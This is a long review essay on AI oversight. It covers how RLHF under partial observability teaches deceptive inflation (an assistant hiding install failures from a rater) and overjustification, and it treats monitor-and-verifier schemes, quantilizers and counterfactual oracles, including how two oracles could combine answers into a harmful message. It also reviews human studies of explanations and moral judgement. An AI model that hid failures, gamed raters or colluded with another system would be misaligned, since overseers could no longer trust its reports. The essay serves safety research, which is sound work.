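Suppose that what happens fully determines what the raters see, that the best-looking policy isn't truly best, and that the truly best policy doesn't look best. Then the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It has a higher J_obs than the truly best policy but a lower J, so by the equation its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. That requires higher overestimates, lower underestimates or both. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a requirement that the change in the raters' error be at least as large as the loss in true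 value.

Their simplest example is an assistant that installs software while a rater reads the log. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. When the log shows no output, the rater doesn't know whether the assistant hid a failure or never attempted the installation. If the rater isn't suspicious enough, the assistant learns to hide its failures.

Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, a rater may take silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job. The assistant then learns to print a long log that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work happened, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Similarly, a planner might prefer an embankment that the official can visit, even if restoring a wetland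 would protect more people, because the wetland's benefits are harder to see.

Designers can correct for some of this if they know what raters believe when they see a given log. In four small tests, ordinary training never found the best policy, while a corrected version found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because in theory the ratings didn't contain enough information to identify the best policy. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests giving the model that learns to predict ratings only what the raters saw, a simpler correction for cases where the model is no better than the rater at interpreting the observations.

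*RLHS* (2025) extends the argument from people who can't see everything to people who can't predict what will follow. The official might read every page of the flood plan and still be like a rater with a silent log, because the plan's consequences haven't happened yet.

Li and colleagues try to deter agents from hiding things. A monitor reads the full record of what an agent did and looks for deception, a verifier checks the monitor's claims, and the agent loses reward for each claim the verifier confirms. They prove that the agent will behave honestly if the verifier is accurate enough and the penalty outweighs what the agent gains by deceiving. In role-playing tests with small models, the method reduced deception by 26% more than the best alternative. But the verifier checks claims against a record of past events, so it could confirm that the planner left the silt out of its report but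 not that the silt will flood the town.

### The best-looking of a thousand plans

The theorem puts a lower limit on how much error the best-looking policy must exploit, but it doesn't tell us how much to expect. A simple model gives a sense of the numbers. Let the apparent merit A of a plan be its true value V plus an inspection error E:

A = V + E

Suppose V and E are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Apparent merit then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve is about 3.24 on average, so the best-looking of 1,000 plans has an apparent merit of about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 on average.

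On average, half of that score is true value and half is error. The chance that a plan's true value alone exceeds 4.6 is about one in 470,000, while the chance that its value and its error both exceed 2.3, which also gives a score above 4.6, is about one in 8,700. High scores therefore come mostly from plans that are fairly good and that the inspection also overrated by a fair amount.

The chosen plan still has a true value of about 2.3, far above average, although the best of the thousand has a true value of 3.24. Under these assumptions, the chance that the chosen plan is worse than average is only about one in a thousand. Widening the search to a million plans raises the chosen plan's true value to about 3.4.

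An aid can change the result by changing how much inspection errors vary. For a search of 1,000 plans:

| Standard deviation of errors | Winner's apparent merit | Its true value | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

An aid that halves the errors leads to a better plan that looks less impressive. If films and stories instead give plans more ways to look good or bad regardless of their value, errors might double. The overseer would then see a plan that looks much better but is worse, and could easily conclude that the aid had worked.

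An overseer who knew all this could discount the score of 4.6 to 2.3. That would correct their expectations, but it wouldn't change which plan comes top. If every plan that reaches the overseer scores about 4.6, the scores, discounted or not, can't help them tell which plans are better, even though the true values still vary with a standard deviation of about 0.7. An aid could therefore have a high d′ in an experiment with ordinary plans and a much lower one with plans that a search has selected for looking good through the aid.

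The result is much worse if errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x, in either direction, is 1/x² for any x above 1. Half of all errors are smaller than 1.4, but the largest favourable error among 1,000 plans is typically about 27, while the largest true value is still only 3.24. The plan with the huge error is chosen almost regardless of its true value, so the true value of the chosen plan averages only about 0.1. With a million plans, that average falls to nearly zero, which is hardly better than picking a plan at random.

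Inspection errors could well be like this. An official's error in judging the cost of an embankment has some natural limit, but a map that ends at the border can leave out anything from a field to a city.

The model also assumes that errors are unrelated to true value, which may be too optimistic. Draining the wetlands helps the flood plan save the region money, but it also helps cause the flood in the town. When the same feature makes a plan look better while making it worse, searching for the best-looking plan favours harmful plans, and picking a plan at random would be safer.

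### Hostile planners, wide searches and narrow ones

Only the argument about deliberately designed siren worlds depends on the planner being hostile. Limiting the number of options gives little protection against such a planner, because if it can write one deceptive plan, it can write all ten on a shortlist.

The arguments from marketing worlds and selection arithmetic depend only on a wide search, and both are much weaker when the search is narrow. With the heavy-tailed errors above, the chance that at least one plan has a favourable error larger than 10 is over 99% among 1,000 plans, but only about 5% among ten. Narrowing the search therefore looks like a real defence, though it also excludes good plans.

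However, the number of plans the official sees can be misleading. Lang and colleagues' result concerns training, in which a system tries many behaviours and keeps those that raters like. A planner trained this way might propose only one plan, but that plan could still reflect everything the planner had learned about what officials approve of.

The reporter in the vault can also turn out dishonest without being hostile, because imitating people was good enough in training. It does harm only when it faces a plan that would fool people. A narrow search produces fewer such plans, but the flood plan would fool many officials even if nobody had searched for deceptive plans. This affects Grace's objection least, because a well-meaning planner with only one plan can still leave out the town.

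Armstrong's and Yudkowsky's arguments about summaries are strongest when summaries are selected for their effect on the reader. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to remove that selection. Their predictor would learn from a fixed dataset to estimate how likely statements are to be true, and its training would never use what happened after someone read its answers. It would treat "an expert claimed that the town is safe" and "the town is safe" as separate statements, so that it doesn't learn to repeat what people say. They argue that a dangerous predictor would need to make many coordinated errors, and that nothing in this training would favour such a pattern. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain assumptions hold.

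If this works, it would answer much of the worry about persuasion. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since a network might hold beliefs that it can't put into words. Their guarantee also doesn't cover systems that other people build around the predictor. A planner could use the predictor to assess a thousand flood plans and choose the one with the best predicted outcome. Although the predictor wouldn't be trying to persuade anyone, the planner would still tend to choose a plan that the predictor had overrated.

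## The view that it depends on who makes the aid and how plans are chosen

On an intermediate view, whether an aid informs or persuades depends mostly on who made it and how the plan was chosen. An aid should inform people if the planner hasn't searched too hard for a plan that looks good, the aid's maker gains nothing from their approval, and they can easily check its claims. These conditions come from separate lines of research, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

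### Stopping at an acceptable plan

Armstrong, who described siren worlds as a danger of unlimited search, thought a less ambitious search would be fairly safe. People could decide what counts as an acceptable world and pick one at random from those that qualify. He also considered ranking only a thousand or so random worlds, but preferred a reader's suggestion to go through worlds one at a time and take the first acceptable one.

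Suppose the official would accept one flood plan in a hundred, and one plan in a million is deceptive, meaning it does harm but looks better than any honest plan. If the official takes the first plan that passes, the chance that it is deceptive is one in 10,000. If the planner drafts 1,000 plans and the official takes the best-looking one, the chance is one in 1,000, and with a million drafts it rises to 63%.

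The drawback is that the first acceptable plan may be only just acceptable. Searching only a few plans may also turn up no good ones. Armstrong guessed that people would have to rank at least a trillion random worlds to find good ones. He suggested instead choosing candidates that differ in important decisions, such as which charities to support. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions of this kind lead to about 33 million possible futures. A marketing world is unlikely to be among so few, but some should be good because they differ in ways that matter.

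Armstrong added that none of these decisions may switch on an AI that is trying to pass inspection. A planner trained on officials' approval breaks this rule. Its drafts are not a random sample of flood plans, so the one-in-a-million figure does not apply to them.

Satisficing, which means accepting anything above a minimum standard, has a weakness even without such training. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) notes that a satisficing AI might build a second AI that maximises, because maximising is a very effective way to meet a minimum. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) replaces the minimum with a target range, which gives an agent less reason to go to extremes. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models by maximising one criterion and requiring the others only to meet a minimum, but leaves open whether this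 prevents over-optimisation.

### Picking at random from the top

MIRI's page announced a more precise proposal, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. It starts from an ordinary distribution of plans, such as those human engineers might write, with each plan weighted by how likely they are to write it. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random. If q is 100%, it imitates the engineers. As q shrinks towards zero, it comes closer to always picking the highest-scoring plan.

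If the quantilizer keeps only the top 1%, each plan that remains becomes at most 100 times as likely as before. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the ordinary distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm the plan does that its score leaves out, and assume this is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

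E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c]/q

where E stands for the average. The quantilizer's expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the ordinary distribution.

If one ordinary plan in 10,000 is deceptive and q is 1%, the chance of picking a deceptive plan is at most 0.0001/0.01, or 1%, even if the deceptive plans have the highest scores. If q is 0.01%, the limit is 100%, which gives no protection.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on each plan's probability achieves a higher expected score. But a random pick from the top is usually not the best plan available. We can roughly estimate how much value is lost using the earlier model, in which a plan's apparent merit is its true value plus an inspection error. The table shows the average true value of the chosen plan.

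| How the plan is chosen | Bell-curve errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best-looking of 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Random pick from the top 1% | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Random pick from the top 10% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Random pick from all plans | 0 | 0 |

Picking at random from the top 10% of plans loses nearly half the value when errors follow a bell curve, but does much better than taking the best-looking plan when errors have heavy tails. The right q depends on which kind of error the official makes, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

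AI researchers have found a similar pattern when a system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), quality rises and then falls as N grows, and lowering the scores of unusual answers prevented the decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which the decline is inevitable, and reports that hedged selection does significantly better than always taking the top answer.

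The gains can be modest. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), robot-control models chose among 75 candidate actions. Without any selection, 43.8% of runs finished the task safely. Picking at random, with better odds for higher-scoring candidates, raised this by eight or nine percentage points. Making the choice much more random lost most of that gain.

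### When ordinary plans are unsafe

A quantilizer's safety depends on the plans it starts from. A region's engineers might well propose draining a wetland, so suppose that 5% of their ordinary plans push floodwater over the border. With q at 10%, the chance of choosing such a plan is at most 50%. These plans look good in the region's accounts, so they could all be in the top tenth, and the quantilizer would then pick one of them half the time. With q at 1%, it might always pick one of them.

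*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model as the ordinary distribution, by asking it to write as a good person planning the task. The model might write as someone who only thinks they are good. A smaller q also requires more samples, about 100 for a plan from the top 1%, which makes it more likely that one sample imitates a deceptive AI posing as an expert. The post concludes that quantilizing adds little to the language model itself. A commenter replied that quantilizers should be compared with systems that maximise, and that unsafe training data is a bigger worry than the statistics of selection.

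Quantilizers also do badly in repeated games, according to MIRI. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that the added risk compounds. If a planner quantilizes a twelve-step plan one step at a time with q at 10%, each step can make a harmful sequence ten times as likely, so twelve steps can make it 10¹² times as likely. Quantilizing the whole plan at once limits the increase to a factor of ten.

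The assumption that hidden effects are never good also matters. Suppose 1% of ordinary plans flood a town, another 1% save one, and the score ignores both effects. The hidden effects average out to zero, so the ordinary distribution looks harmless, but a quantilizer with q at 1% might pick only the plans that flood a town. Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if hidden benefits and hidden harms can both be arbitrarily large, only plain imitation has a guarantee. A related post, *when to use quantilization*, argues that fully general, autonomous tasks meet this condition because their effects can spread so far.

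Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games, using recordings of human play as the ordinary distribution. Each game had a score that was easy to exploit. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a system that maximised those points fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximiser in all three games but did less well against plain imitation. In the hopping game, only the quantilizer with q at 1% clearly beat imitation. Imitation was somewhat better in the other two games, including video pinball, the only game in which the theory offered a guarantee.

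So far, the evidence that quantilizing is safer than maximising is stronger than the evidence that it improves on copying people. An official might reasonably prefer competent engineers' plans without any optimisation, unless those plans are too weak to solve the problem.

### Oracles with nothing to gain from persuasion

Even if the search is restricted, the planner still writes its own report. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) looked for ways to get useful answers from an AI without giving it a reason to influence its readers. They assumed the worst case, an oracle that values release above any other reward and is capable enough to give an answer that would get people to release it.

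Their counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Most of the time, its operators switch it off with no reward and then read what it wrote. Occasionally, at random, a device hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system later compares the answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer, one suitable reward is

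R = −(F − o)² if nobody reads the answer, and R = 0 otherwise

The oracle does best by giving the average value F would have if nobody read the answer. It gains nothing by persuading readers, because its reward doesn't depend on what they do.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with an experiment on invented companies whose profits depend partly on forecasts. If the oracle's forecast is public, a company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, an oracle scored on what happens after publication could predict 10.5 and be exactly right, because the prediction itself raises the profit to 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6, which is correct if nobody reads the forecast, but the company earns 7.8 if people do.

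This kind of error is welcome in a warning. If asked how high the water will be in the town in year 20, the oracle would describe the floods that follow if nobody sees the forecast. If the official reads it and rejects the plan, the town stays dry and the forecast turns out wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) calls such forecasts self-negating prophecies, and notes that an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true might phrase its answers to make them come true.

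The hidden answers are hard to score. To learn whether a medical treatment works, people must sometimes give the treatment without reading the oracle's answer. For the flood plan, the region would sometimes have to drain the wetlands without seeing the forecast, then wait twenty years to reward the oracle. Simulated outcomes could shorten the wait, but then the oracle would learn to predict the simulation. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which the hidden answers occur only in the model the AI uses for planning, so nobody has to hide real ones.

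People also have to resist asking a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden. Otherwise, the first oracle might predict what happens after people read the second one's answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle is restricted differently. It can only pick its answer from a short list that people have made sure is safe, such as "yes" and "no". An oracle choosing among ten flood plans could name a number from one to ten but couldn't add a film or a moving speech. People still read its answers, though, and a prediction that a share will rise can make investors buy that share. The design therefore works best when knowing the answer doesn't change which answer is right.

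The reward must cover only one question at a time, or the oracle could give a series of answers that are safe separately but dangerous together. Two oracles could do the same if, for example, each supplied half of the code identifying one of 1,024 possible answers to a question. If people couldn't check the first half before asking for the second, the oracles could combine their halves into a harmful message.

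Some choices are hard to score even after they have been carried out. For a list of research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a random one, then rewarding the oracle for how much better people judge its choice to be. A region with one river can't make this comparison, because it can't carry out two flood plans at once. Officials who judged the result before year 15 would still reward the flood plan, so limiting an oracle to a ten-word vocabulary doesn't stop it from picking a bad plan that its judges will like.

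Neither design gives an oracle more knowledge. An oracle that doesn't understand silt could honestly but wrongly forecast that the town will stay dry. But if an AI has no stake in the official's approval, there is less reason to expect its mistakes to favour the plan. The same reasoning supports debates between opposed AI systems and approval screens built on trusted records.

### When explanations help people catch mistakes

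How much independence matters depends partly on how easily people can catch errors themselves. The best evidence comes from experiments in which an AI recommends an answer, sometimes with an explanation, and a person decides whether to accept it.

In the early studies that made explanations look useful, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people, as Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will improve their accuracy, even if they understand nothing new.

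Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as people. In their experiments, 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not help significantly more than just showing how confident the AI was. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. If each recommendation is a plan, this lowers both H and F.

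The opposite shift is also possible. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe an earlier study that forced people to think harder, for example by making them wait for the explanation. Participants were less likely to accept advice when it was wrong, but also when it was right.

Vasconcelos and colleagues thought earlier explanations had failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

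In small and medium-sized mazes, the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. The gain in accuracy matters because people could have accepted fewer wrong answers just by being more suspicious. When the path appeared as written directions, such as "left, up, right", people did no better than with no explanation.

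The researchers then tried making mistakes obvious by colouring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, though that is a very small group. People also relied less on wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

These experiments are encouraging about people's ability to check plans, but they used an aid designed to help. The drawn path always showed the AI's error, and the blue line pointed it out. A planner selected for getting approval would have no incentive to draw that line.

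*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the AI's answer. It lists 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and its confidence would have been enough without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld knew the results when they classified the explanations.

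An AI doesn't have to be accurate to help. In one hypothetical example, a person is right 80% of the time and an AI only 10%. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, and otherwise works alone, together they are right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time.

Fok and Weld stress that the same kind of display can help people check the answer to one question and be useless for another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to confirm that the critic liked the film, because the last line may call it terrible. Similarly, a valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but an invalid path doesn't prove that there is no way out.

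They also consider a maze with three exits, where people must judge which exit is closest. They expect that showing the path to the recommended exit would help little, while showing the shortest path to each exit would help people compare them. An official choosing between flood plans has much the same problem, because a table of losses for the recommended plan can't show that it is the best one. The official also needs the losses for the version that leaves the wetlands alone, calculated in the same way and including the town.

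The silt forecast resembles the tasks that Fok and Weld consider hard to verify, such as predicting whether someone will commit another crime, where chance and unseen factors affect the result. They think most real decisions are like this. The official has to judge such forecasts mainly by whether the forecaster is competent and has no stake in the answer.

Newer work complicates these findings but does not overturn them. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites both Bansal and Vasconcelos, and warns that people can rate an AI's help highly without having noticed its mistakes. It also describes a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images before and after seeing an AI's estimate. The experts gave inaccurate AI estimates more weight when these matched their own initial errors. An official who already believes that flood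 damage stops at the border might likewise check a report carefully and still accept a map that ends there.

Easy checks also help only if people use them. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) reports a computer simulation with no human participants. Making verification easier did not by itself reduce the harm from mistakes, because simulated users kept copying others who didn't check. When they could see others checking, nearly all of them checked too.

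## The view that moral intuition is the wrong judge of unfamiliar plans

Even if the official could watch an accurate film of the flood plan's first fifty years, made by someone with no stake in the decision, the official would still have to judge whether what happens in it is acceptable. Some philosophers and psychologists think people do this badly when a plan is unlike anything they know, because their moral feelings come from experience with different situations. If they are right, the official is likely to judge an unfamiliar plan badly even after seeing a perfect preview.

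### Where moral instincts get their training

In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), the psychologist Joshua Greene argues that automatic moral responses can get the information they need from genes, culture or personal experience, but that it would be a "cognitive miracle" if they worked reliably on problems for which none of these had prepared us. He compares intuition to a camera's automatic settings, which are quick and usually good enough, and deliberate reasoning to manual mode, which is slower and easier to get wrong but adapts to any scene.

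Greene's best-known examples are two dilemmas about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, and most people approve. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people disapprove, and few can explain the difference. Greene thinks the aversion to pushing comes from a world in which such violence usually does harm and no good, and that it doesn't adjust to a case where pushing saves more lives than it takes.

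The philosopher Peter Singer made a related argument in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). Philosophers often reject a moral theory because it implies something that feels wrong. Singer replied that if such feelings are a residue of our evolutionary history, it isn't clear why they should count against a theory. If extended far enough, his argument would also discredit the feeling that flooding 9,000 people is bad, and the official would have little left to judge with. Greene's argument is narrower, because he would still have people rely on intuition for familiar problems.

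Greene expects intuition to do fairly well within a group, where it restrains selfishness, and much worse between groups with competing interests. The flood plan is a problem between groups, since the region gains and the town loses. Freiman, in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, argues that Greene misunderstands what his principles imply for some everyday decisions. That defence of intuition doesn't obviously extend to regional flood policy.

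In *Neurons and normativity*, Dale examines the harder question of what counts as unfamiliar. Chess is a bizarre activity, but a chess master has excellent intuitions about it. Greene could answer that chess is familiar to the master. But then nobody can tell whether a plan is unfamiliar without knowing what its judge has experienced, and even the judge may not be able to tell. An official who has approved dozens of embankments would find the flood plan familiar, because each step is familiar and the official hasn't noticed that the combination is new.

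### The rat and the slow poison

In *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017), Greene uses a distinction from computer science to explain why intuition is inflexible. A model-free learner attaches good or bad feelings directly to actions, according to how they turned out before. A model-based learner builds a map of what causes what and uses it to choose. In one standard experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then feed the rat until it wants no more and return it to the lever. Under some conditions it keeps pressing, because the good feeling is attached to pressing the lever rather than to the food.

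Another of Greene's rats, closer to the official's position, has a favourite food containing a poison that it can't detect and that builds up slowly until the rat dies. The silt works in much the same way, and an official who learned from the plan's early results would come to like such plans. Greene also suspects that model-free learning generally misses side effects, which might help explain why indirect harm troubles people less.

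If rats could understand a warning about poison, it would help only those that had a model of what pressing the lever leads to, and not those that had merely learned to like the lever. But a model that leaves out the poison wouldn't protect the rat, and the official's model of the flood plan comes from the planner's report. Explicit reasoning about the plan will therefore beat intuition only if someone has included the silt in the model. Thinking for longer isn't enough either, because someone who doesn't know which feelings to discount may just end up with a compromise between the good ones and the bad ones.

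### Regular environments and prompt feedback

Experts do have good intuitions about some complicated matters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals, give two conditions for such intuitions. The environment must be regular, with stable links between cues that people can notice and what happens next. People must also have a chance to learn those links, which takes long practice and quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck, as in poker, where good moves reliably improve a player's chances. Confidence is a poor guide to skill, because people without expertise don't realise when they lack knowledge.

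Rivers are probably regular enough that a hydrologist who had watched many of them silt up might feel uneasy about the flood plan before calculating anything. The problem is the feedback, because an official who approved two such plans a year would approve about 30 before the first one flooded anybody, and the complaints would then come from outside the region. If a plan depended on something nobody had tried, the official wouldn't even know whether the environment was regular.

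Kahneman and Klein's conditions fit predictions best, because events show whether a prediction was right. The flood will show whether the official was right about the water, but not whether it is acceptable to flood a town to benefit two million other people. Greene therefore asks for both a representative set of cases and feedback that reflects the learner's own values. An official who hears mainly from grateful residents of the region does not get such feedback.

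### Railton's reply, and practice on simulated cases

In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) cites neuroscience research suggesting that the emotional system learns flexibly, and he rejects the view that intuition is a set of push-button reflexes. In his main example, a defence lawyer in a murder trial has presented overwhelming evidence but senses that she is losing the jury. She drops her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. Her feeling drew on years of experience that she only dimly understood.

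Greene agrees with most of this, and notes Railton's warning that intuitions trained on biased or unrepresentative experience will be biased too. But in Greene's version of the story, a prosecutor reads the jury even better and wins the conviction of an innocent man by playing subtly on its racial prejudice. The ability to sense what will move people can serve either side, and a planner trained on officials' approval might have a lot of it. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* adds that philosophers must still give reasons to trust a particular intuition, even if sophisticated learning produced it.

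If intuition learns from cases, simulations could perhaps supply the cases. In a month, an official might approve or reject 300 simulated flood plans and see fifty years of results from each one in a minute. That would remove the delay in feedback, and the official might learn to feel uneasy about plans that drain wetlands.

Greene's requirements still apply to the simulated cases. As he points out, learning to fish in the Caribbean may be adequate training for the Mediterranean but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. Practice on ordinary river plans might fail to prepare an official for a plan that works in a new way. If the simulated map ended at the regional border, practice would do harm, because plans that flooded neighbouring regions would appear to end well.

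Some evidence also suggests that experience changes feelings more readily than choices. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, including an experiment that gave 60 people the footbridge dilemma in text and in virtual reality. Paramedics and fire commanders chose to push the person off the bridge about as often as untrained people did, but their heart rates rose less and they felt less regret. This is weak evidence against training with simulations, because the professionals' work had given them no feedback on the choice in this dilemma.

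### Judging in text and acting in virtual reality

People may respond differently to a simulated dilemma than to a written one, even without any training. In *Affective basis of judgment-behavior discrepancy in virtual experiences of moral dilemmas*, Patil, Cogoni and colleagues (2014) gave the same people four switch-type dilemmas in both forms, about 100 days apart on average. In the text session, participants said whether sacrificing one person was appropriate. In the virtual session, on an ordinary computer screen, they had ten seconds to act and then watched the train run somebody over. The 34 people analysed chose the sacrifice in an average of 76% of the text dilemmas and 95% of the virtual ones. The researchers had expected fewer sacrifices in the virtual session, on the theory that stronger emotion makes people less willing to sacrifice anyone.

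The order in which people saw the two formats mattered. Of the 19 people who read the text first, 11 chose to sacrifice more often on screen and none chose to do so less often. Of the 15 who began on screen, 10 chose to sacrifice equally often in both formats, and the overall difference in that group could have been chance. The format an official sees first might influence a later verdict, though these groups were small.

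In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) presented the footbridge dilemma through a virtual reality headset. Participants stood behind a large man while a train approached five people, who shouted for help. A voice told participants that they could push the man to save the others, but that it was their choice. In the first study, 70% of the 20 people who wore the headset pushed him. Of the 20 who read the dilemma instead, 20% called pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it. A second study with 60 members of the public found a similar gap.

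The results of later experiments vary a good deal. The table shows how often people chose or approved the sacrifice in the placebo group from *Alcohol, empathy, and morality* and in three other experiments that Pucci and Gagliardi summarise.

| Experiment | Dilemma | Text | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues | Switch type | 76% | 95% |
| Francis and colleagues, first study | Footbridge | 20% | 70% |
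| Francis and colleagues, second study | Footbridge | 10% | 63% |
| *Alcohol, empathy, and morality*, placebo group | Footbridge | 25% | 75% |
| Experiment with 82 people, pushing version | Footbridge | 18% | 53% |
| Experiment with 107 people | Footbridge | 31% | 43% |
| Experiment with 60 people | Switch | 77% | 82% |

All the differences are in the same direction, but the last two are small enough that they could be due to chance. Two further experiments, on whom a driver should hit in an unavoidable crash, found hardly any difference between text and virtual reality.

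Seeing the victims may make inaction feel worse, as Patil's and Francis's teams both suggested, but that can't be the whole explanation. In *Simulating Moral Actions* (Francis, Terbeck and colleagues, 2017), participants read dilemmas and answered by pushing or pulling a robotic arm, without seeing any victims. They chose the sacrifice 54% of the time. A comparison group called it acceptable 33% of the time and said they would do it 41% of the time, although the difference between 54% and 41% was borderline significant. Other researchers made the deaths of the five less visible in one experiment and more visible in another, and neither change had a clear effect.

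It is therefore hard to predict how a film of the flood plan would affect the official. The experiments also can't show which response a preview should produce, because people disagree about the right answer to the footbridge dilemma. People who think five lives outweigh one will say that virtual reality improved decisions, while those who think it wrong to use a person as a barrier will say that it made them worse. Unless people agree on which choices are good and bad, we can't calculate H or F, and so can't calculate d′.

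The official's situation partly resembles both settings. Approving a plan is an action, because it sets the plan in motion, but the official has weeks to decide. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a driving experiment in which people had two seconds to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Only 43% hit the one, compared with about 89% in an earlier experiment that allowed four seconds. If a preview demands an immediate verdict, that verdict may partly reflect the time pressure. It seems safer to ask for a judgement both before and after the film, and to treat a change of mind as a reason to look at the plan again.

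### Judging options side by side

A simple comparison can change moral verdicts too. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, At Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017) showed people the switch and footbridge dilemmas together. People who see only one dilemma usually approve of acting in the switch case and disapprove in the footbridge case. Those who saw both tended to give the same answer to each, with some approving of acting in both cases and others in neither.

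In *Moral preference reversals*, Sager reports six studies with 719 participants in total. Participants rated two actions, killing a person directly to save many others and killing a person indirectly to save a few. They thought the direct killing was worse when they rated the actions separately, but thought the indirect killing was worse when they rated them side by side.

Paharia and colleagues, whose drug-price stories produced a similar reversal, regard separate ratings as closer to intuition and joint ratings as closer to reflection. But comparison seems to do more than correct mistaken intuitions. If that were all it did, people who saw both trolley dilemmas should have moved towards the same answer. Barak-Corren and colleagues warn that comparison might instead polarise people.

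In further studies, participants had to choose between two harmful actions. They preferred the one that saved more lives, even though it was the more aversive. Comparing the actions hadn't removed the aversion, but it apparently led people to overrule it based on the number of lives saved, which is closer to replacing intuition than to correcting it. That would help the official only if the numbers included the town's losses.

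Comparison can also improve detection without changing how anyone feels about either plan. Take the overseers without an aid in the earlier example, whose d′ was 1.28. Suppose half of all plans are bad and the overseers judge one plan at a time, using the best possible threshold. The share they get right is

Φ(d′/2) = Φ(0.64) = 74%

where Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. If they see one bad plan and one good plan together and reject the more suspicious one, the share rises to

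Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(0.91) = 82%

The gain comes from comparing two impressions, and it depends on one of the plans being good. If a planner offered two bad plans and the official had to pick one, a bad plan would always go ahead.

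## Do vivid accounts of consequences make judgement more accurate?

Besides deciding whether a plan is right, an overseer has to judge how likely its consequences are and how bad they would be. A picture of the town's main street under water could affect both judgements. Most research on vivid accounts measures persuasion. Researchers give one group a story and another something plainer, then compare how much each group agrees with the message. *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* reviews 17 meta-analyses, published between 1997 and 2023, that each pool the results of many such experiments.

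Far fewer studies compare people's answers with a correct answer. These studies have used the laws of probability, a quiz about a disease, or people's later reports of their own feelings as the standard. No experiment seems to have given people vivid accounts of both good and bad plans and measured how well they told the plans apart.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

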